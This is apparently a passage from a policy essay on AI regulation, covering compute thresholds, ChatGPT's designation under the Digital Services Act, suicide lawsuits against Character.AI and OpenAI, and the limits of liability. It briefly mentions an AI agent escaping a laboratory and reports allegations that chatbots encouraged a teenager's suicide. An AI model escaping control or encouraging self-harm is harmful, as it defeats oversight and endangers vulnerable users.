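A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2027 could then match one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ in 2024. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the EU's presumption would not apply to it.

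Developers can also improve a model's results after training. A reasoning model works through many steps before it answers, and a user can have it attempt the same problem a hundred times, but neither counts as training. Scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and run for hours, adds further abilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepted that a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk because of its reach, scalability or scaffolding.

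Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, creates another gap because the small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far fewer operations. The Commission's guidelines partly address this for a developer's own models. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from met the test. But this rule secures only the basic duties, and it is harder to apply to a rival that collects the answers through an ordinary account.

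A fixed threshold can also become too broad as chips become cheaper, because more companies will cross it with models that are far from the most advanced. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. Reaching California's threshold would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions, close to the cost test that New York dropped.

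The EU can respond fairly quickly. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. Adding a new kind of service to the DMA, by contrast, takes new legislation. In California, a state agency will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

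Lawmakers could instead base duties on capability, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network. This is the closest measure of the actual danger, and the AI Act already allows it. But tests become too easy as models improve, and a developer that would face new duties if its model scored high has a reason not to test thoroughly.

Users are easier to count, and their number is a suitable measure for harms that grow with an audience, such as misleading information about an election. It is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that escapes a laboratory, because the agent may have no users.

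A test based on the developer would cover all of a large company's models, including distilled ones. California and New York use revenue only alongside compute, so they don't get this benefit. A revenue test also misses well-funded newcomers such as Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had sold a product.

Training compute is probably still the best first filter, because a developer knows the amount before training ends. It would be a bad way to decide which models to ban, but it is more defensible for deciding which need careful testing, since testing a harmless model is a modest expense for a company that can afford to train one. The test results could then determine whether stricter duties apply.

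### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, sets a threshold of 45 million monthly EU users for its strictest tier. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that tier. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026. The company confirmed to Euractiv that this figure covers only search, according to PYMNTS.

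Google Search and Bing were previously the only services in the search-engine category. Bing has 119 million reported users, fewer than ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to queries, including by searching the web.

The alternative was to call ChatGPT an online platform, the category for services such as social networks that distribute users' content to the public. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload.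 Treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content. That is a good reason to avoid the label, although a court deciding a claim for damages would still have to examine who or what produced the answer.

OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to minors, elections, public security and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also assess risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must undergo independent audits every year, open data to approved researchers and publish a searchable record of its advertisements. The maximum fine for violations is 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

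The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months to comply, until January 2027. This deadline falls about 15 months after OpenAI first reported more than 45 million users, and almost two years before the DMA could apply to ChatGPT's search feature on the basis of user numbers. The DSA can apply earlier because, unlike the DMA, it has no three-year test.

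The main dispute is over which conversations the designation covers. In Stan's example of a local election, a request to list the candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for might not. The legal scholar Joan Barata had warned in 2025 that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*.

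Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) read the designation more broadly in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the Commission treated Snapchat similarly when it designated the app for its social network and not its messaging. The DSA also requires a company to examine "related systems", which could include the chat function.

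The broader reading seems better, since the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches the web first, and users may not notice the difference. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that lawmakers wrote the law for search engines and that the Commission counted only search users. The choice of reading matters most for mental health. Somebody in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours without triggering a search, so the riskiest conversations could have the weakest legal coverage.

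Enforcement can be slow even after designation. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026, two years after designating it. At that pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in late summer 2028.

Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that the DSA suits chatbots' effects on public debate better than the AI Act does, because the AI Act concentrates on measurable risks. This argument is fairly persuasive for elections and news, but it applies less well to cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the danger comes from the model's abilities rather than its role as a source of information.

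### Lawsuits and orders after the fact

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots, which play fictional characters. She argued that the app was defective, while the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words.

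Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed. She also let claims against Google, which had close ties to the company, continue.

Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. No court decided whether the app was defective, so the case leaves other developers with less guidance than a judgment would have.

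Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had died that April, and they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods of suicide. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September.

Neither product change proves what a lawsuit can achieve by itself, because other families had also sued and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. But both companies acted long before a trial, and much faster than defendants in most large antitrust cases. An age limit is easier to introduce than a new system for sharing search data, and it costs the company less than giving up its main source of profit. Public anger over a child's death probably also puts more pressure on a company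 than a complaint from a rival.

Privacy authorities can act faster still. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asking users to confirm their age. The authority did not need a list of AI products because the EU's general privacy law already applied. The changes were quick but limited, since a child could get past the new age check by giving a false answer.

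### Where liability gives too little protection

The chatbot suits involve an identifiable victim and a written record of the conversations, but a court must still decide how much a chatbot contributed to a suicide that may have had several causes. Liability works best when the harm is also small enough for the company to pay for. A developer that expects to pay will look for cheap precautions that a regulator might never think of.

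Lawsuits work less well when nobody can trace the harm. A criminal might use a downloaded model to write thousands of fraudulent messages, and the victims would not know which developer to sue. Lawsuits also work less well against misleading election answers, because each voter suffers too little harm to justify suing, even if the total harm is large.

A new EU directive will make some claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. This helps only injured people who can identify the product that harmed them.

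Very large harms are a more basic problem, because Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause could apply even to the largest AI developers. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, because it can lose only what it has. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though this would save the public five times the cost. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

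### What carries over from competition policy

Legislators can base AI safety rules on earlier cases, as they did with the DMA. In October 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, California adopted SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators could be specific because families had already shown how the products failed. The law also lets injured people sue, so it combines a fixed minimum standard with liability above it, much as Kolstad and colleagues recommended.

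Definitions based on function also carry over well, since the DSA's definition of a search engine, like the DMA's, could cover at least part of ChatGPT. Enforcement is important in both areas too. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024. The experts broadly agreed that keeping AI rules useful would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical details. Few of them came from industry, and they answered before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, but the DMA's record on search data and cloud services suggests the same conclusion.

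Tests of market power are poorly suited to AI safety. A small company can reasonably be exempt from most competition duties because its customers can leave. But a small company with a dangerous model can harm people who have never been its customers, so the revenue test in California and New York is harder to justify than a similar test in the DMA. The California and New York test makes sense mainly as a way to spare small developers paperwork, and only while training a frontier model remains too expensive for most of them.

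The argument for waiting is also weaker when the harm is irreversible. Waiting for complaints is still sensible when the risk is a chatbot giving bad tax advice, but when the risk is a biological attack, regulators might not have conclusive evidence until after an attack.

Emergency powers are only a partial answer. The Commission's power to recall a model should work fairly well when the model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access in the EU. But the Commission can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded, so the serious testing of downloadable models has to take place before release.
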